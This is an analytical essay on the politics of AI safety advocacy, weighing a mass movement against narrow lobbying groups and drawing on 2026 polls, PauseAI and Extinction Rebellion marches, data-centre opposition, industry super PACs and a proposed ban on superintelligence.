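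He doubts that anyone could steer a popular movement. People join a movement for specific demands and often see changing them as betrayal, but good safety policy has to change with the technology. If campaigners had rallied people around a pause at the level of GPT-4, they would now be defending an unworkable policy. Campaigners for safer cars could move from seat belts to vehicle design because they could count deaths on the road, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction from AI is going down.

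Leicht also expects more popular causes to take over the movement. To attract a crowd, organisers would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment or big companies, which are easier to explain than loss of control over AI. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with a law that does nothing about dangerous models.

Leicht's last objection is about credibility. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks this happened because senators believed that opposition to the ban, voiced in part by populist-right figures such as Steve Bannon, was genuine. If safety funders had organised it, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as fake grassroots support. He also fears that protesters' worst behaviour would damage the reputation of researchers whom officials now trust.

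Leicht would rather support narrow groups that speak for a specific set of people. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by campaigning for laws against child sexual abuse material. Encode also co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the state's later law on the most advanced models. That record supports his advice, but artists' groups and unions, which he also suggests, have less reason to care whether a model can help someone make a weapon, so his plan could also leave out the gravest risks.

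### The reply from organisers

Transformer's 2026 essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for ordinary people) argues that campaigners should build a popular movement. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, writes that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. If the AI safety community avoids politics, he warns, "its concerns will be left out". He would campaign on jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He sees these issues and extinction risk as symptoms of the same problem, which is that a few investors and executives have too much power and no restraints.

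The insiders' record gives this argument some support, since a policy with few organised supporters is easy to undo. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with President Biden's executive order, the British institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. President Trump has since revoked the order, and the EU has postponed some of the Act's main rules.

However, McCoy's premise does not require a mass movement, because Leicht's narrow groups are also organised constituencies that can lobby Congress. McCoy and Leicht disagree mainly about whether safety campaigners should join a broad coalition, and so accept less control over its demands.

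### What the polls show

Organisers would not have to persuade Americans to worry about AI. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

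*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five polls, all based on random samples, because the wording of a single poll can mislead. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI. In the Pew Research Center's poll, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Pew first asked in 2021, the ratio of the first group to the second was about two to one.

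Roser also concludes that most Americans believe future AI could threaten human survival, citing a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned about this. The poll does not quite show that, because the interviewer raised the idea, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, according to the Transformer essay. The two results are compatible, since someone can fear extinction when asked about it and still worry more about their job.

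AI as a whole also ranks low among voters' political priorities. In July, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss, without offering a list. The economy came first with 29%, while AI fell short of the 4% needed to appear in the results. In October, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. Senior congressional staff also expected AI to rank low. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of them expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues.

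A simple calculation shows why a politician might ignore a large majority. Let $s$ be the share of voters who want AI to slow down and $a$ the fraction of them who would change their vote over it. Let $o$ and $b$ be the same quantities for people who want it to speed up. A politician who votes to slow AI down gains

$$\Delta = s\,a - o\,b.$$

If one in 100 of the larger group in the AP-NORC figures (64%) would switch, but one in ten of the smaller group (8%) would, then $\Delta$ is 0.0064 − 0.0080 = −0.0016. The politician loses a little support by siding with the larger group, even though it is eight times the size of the other. Polls measure $s$ and $o$ well but provide little information about $a$ and $b$. Voters can also reward or punish a politician only if they know how she voted, and they usually need an organisation to tell them.

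### Marches and data centres

AI safety protests have grown quickly from almost nothing. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that PauseAI UK, which wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI, held its first protest in 2023 with two people. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at a joint march in London in February 2026 and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. A Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco the next month drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

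The campaign grew much faster in September. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that protesters gathered outside Downing Street after a researcher at Anthropic warned of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) reports that about 1,000 people attended its London rally on 21 November, so at most about one in 20 of the new supporters came.

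Opponents of data centres are far better organised than AI safety campaigners. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes in the United States, counted 833 active opposition groups, more than twice as many as before. It also counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed between January and March. That count combines delayed projects with abandoned ones, so the number of outright victories is smaller. Safety marches have won publicity and recruits, but no law or pause can be clearly traced to them.

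Residents who oppose a data centre can appeal to a local council that has the power to refuse planning permission. They can fill the room when the council decides, and a councillor may lose her seat over a few hundred votes. The noise and the demand for water and electricity are also local. People who want a worldwide pause have no equivalent body to petition, and would need several companies and at least two governments to agree.

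Stopping a data centre does not necessarily make AI safer, though. The developer can build in the next county and train the same model there. Enough refusals might slow the whole industry by making computing power scarce, but a resident who objects to the noise need not care about that. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by people who understand the subject poorly, and gave arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks specialists underestimate what the public can understand.

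Researchers disagree about how much protest achieves. *You should come to the AI protest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites LaGina Gause's finding that legislators respond more to protest when the protesters have few resources and taking part demands a lot of them. It also cites Zeynep Tufekci, who argues that online tools let movements gather enormous crowds without building the organisation that kept earlier movements going. PauseAI UK's surge of online support could have that weakness, which is less likely in a residents' group that has to read planning documents and attend meetings for a year.

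### Have other causes taken over?

Leicht's prediction about popular causes fits one of the autumn's London marches. On 5 December, the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, a British campaign against big technology companies' control of AI, led hundreds of people through the city behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright, data centres and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* links its AI campaign to climate, racial and migrant justice.

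But PauseAI's rally two weeks earlier, which demanded a formal moratorium on advanced AI, seems to have drawn a larger crowd. PauseAI's surge in September also followed a warning about extinction. This counts against McCoy's claim to Transformer that conversations about extinction among rich men in San Francisco would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. Rough estimates of two crowds in one city are weak evidence, but they show that a campaign can grow while keeping the gravest risks in its message.

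A coalition can also agree on a demand without agreeing on the reasons. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, telling the crowd at February's joint march that they had different concerns but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". Sloan writes that he would not have joined a march against AI in general, and came because the demand was so precise. A conditional pause also avoids one of the difficulties Leicht raises, since it does not depend on a threshold that new methods will make obsolete. Its weak point is the word "credibly", because somebody would have to verify that every major company had stopped, including those in China, and the technology for doing that is immature.

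Events have given more support to Leicht's fears about extremists. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after about two weeks. Clips had surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He later said he regretted the language.

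None of this has visibly reduced public concern about AI. But Leicht's concern was that officials would trust safety researchers less, which polls of the public don't measure. Rogers points out that confrontational protest sometimes helps moderates. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 and was unpopular, but researchers at her organisation credit it with drawing attention to home insulation, attention that more moderate groups used to change policy. Leicht accepts that this can happen where the public sees the moderates as clearly separate from the protesters, but he doubts that it would in AI safety, where the same donors might fund both.

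### Money in elections

The AI industry puts pressure on politicians through election spending. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By spring 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million, according to Transformer.

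The cryptocurrency industry had already shown how this can work in 2024, when its main super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had criticized the industry. He lost his seat. The advertisements had little to do with cryptocurrency. Nobody can say how many votes they changed, but other politicians could see that opposing the industry might put their own seats at risk. In the calculation above, such spending has the same effect as a larger $b$, and the AI industry does not have to persuade anyone that AI is safe.

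AI companies take different sides on AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour them. The money may help protect those candidates, but it would also make it easy for opponents to call a safety movement the creation of one company, as Leicht feared.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The most ambitious demand reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

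The bill is not clear evidence for either strategy. Sanders has campaigned against billionaires' power for decades, and voters' anger at AI companies suits his politics. But in February he had also met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at their research institute in Berkeley. AI safety advocates have usually worked this way, with specialists trying to persuade individual politicians.

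The libertarian magazine Reason attacked the bill in November in an article headed *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill's list of precursor traits is open to this criticism. A ban has to cover systems short of superintelligence to work in time, but the less advanced the systems it covers, the more ordinary products it catches. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. That is easier to defend, but engineers already use AI to write code for new models, so the law would have to specify how much help is too much. Campaigners can get a bill introduced with a slogan, but specialists would have to write that definition and the tests for it.

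Democrats won control of Congress in November (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), which improves the chances of a vote on such a bill. But President Trump can veto it, and he opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

### Signs of a party divide

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later the figures were 49% and 56%. From 2023 to 2026, the gap moved by about 22 points because Democrats became more worried and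 Republicans less.

Democrats and Republicans differ more on other questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats' view is now almost wholly unfavourable, according to The Washington Times (2026).

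Small safety protests probably didn't cause this change. It followed Trump's return to office and his support for the AI industry, and people often form opinions in response to politicians they like or dislike. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) fits that explanation. Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, probably because it is Trump's government.

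Republicans and Democrats are so far only partly divided on AI. Similar shares of both want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. In July, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI, the highest figure for any of the 12 subjects Daniller and colleagues asked about. A movement could widen the divide. Extinction Rebellion calls itself non-partisan, but a march that also stands for migrant justice will not attract many Republicans. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that his movement had to avoid the political polarisation of climate change "at all costs".

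### A law or a lasting expectation

The two sides often have different goals. A campaign for a particular law needs a legislative majority on the day of the vote, and can then disband. Narrow groups like Encode suit this work well. A movement in McCoy's sense would change what voters, unions and professions expect, whichever bill is under discussion. That takes longer but is harder for a new president to reverse.

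Unions have shown how expectations about AI can be made to last. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. The writers did not need the public to rank AI among its main concerns. Their union can enforce the terms, and its members have a reason to defend them each time the contract comes up for renewal.

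Professions can also apply rules they already have. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge didn't need a new AI law, because lawyers already had a duty to check what they file. But both examples concern how people use AI at work. Neither a screenwriter nor a judge in such a case can stop a company from releasing a model that helps people make weapons. AI engineering is the profession that could do most about that, but it has no licensing body that can strike off a member.

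Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, takes hope from Britain's campaign against slavery, which combined popular support with lobbying in Parliament. Its founders formed their committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade 20 years later. In 1833 it passed the law abolishing slavery in most of the empire. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years cannot rely on change that slow, and has good reason to put a specific law first.

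Some local organisers are trying to build a more durable movement anyway. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, founded in 2026, wants a treaty on AI between the United States and China. Its members include a student effective altruism group and two unions with about 1,000 members each, so it can reach people who don't read AI safety blogs. The Pitt Democrats are also members, which may make it harder for the coalition to recruit Republicans.
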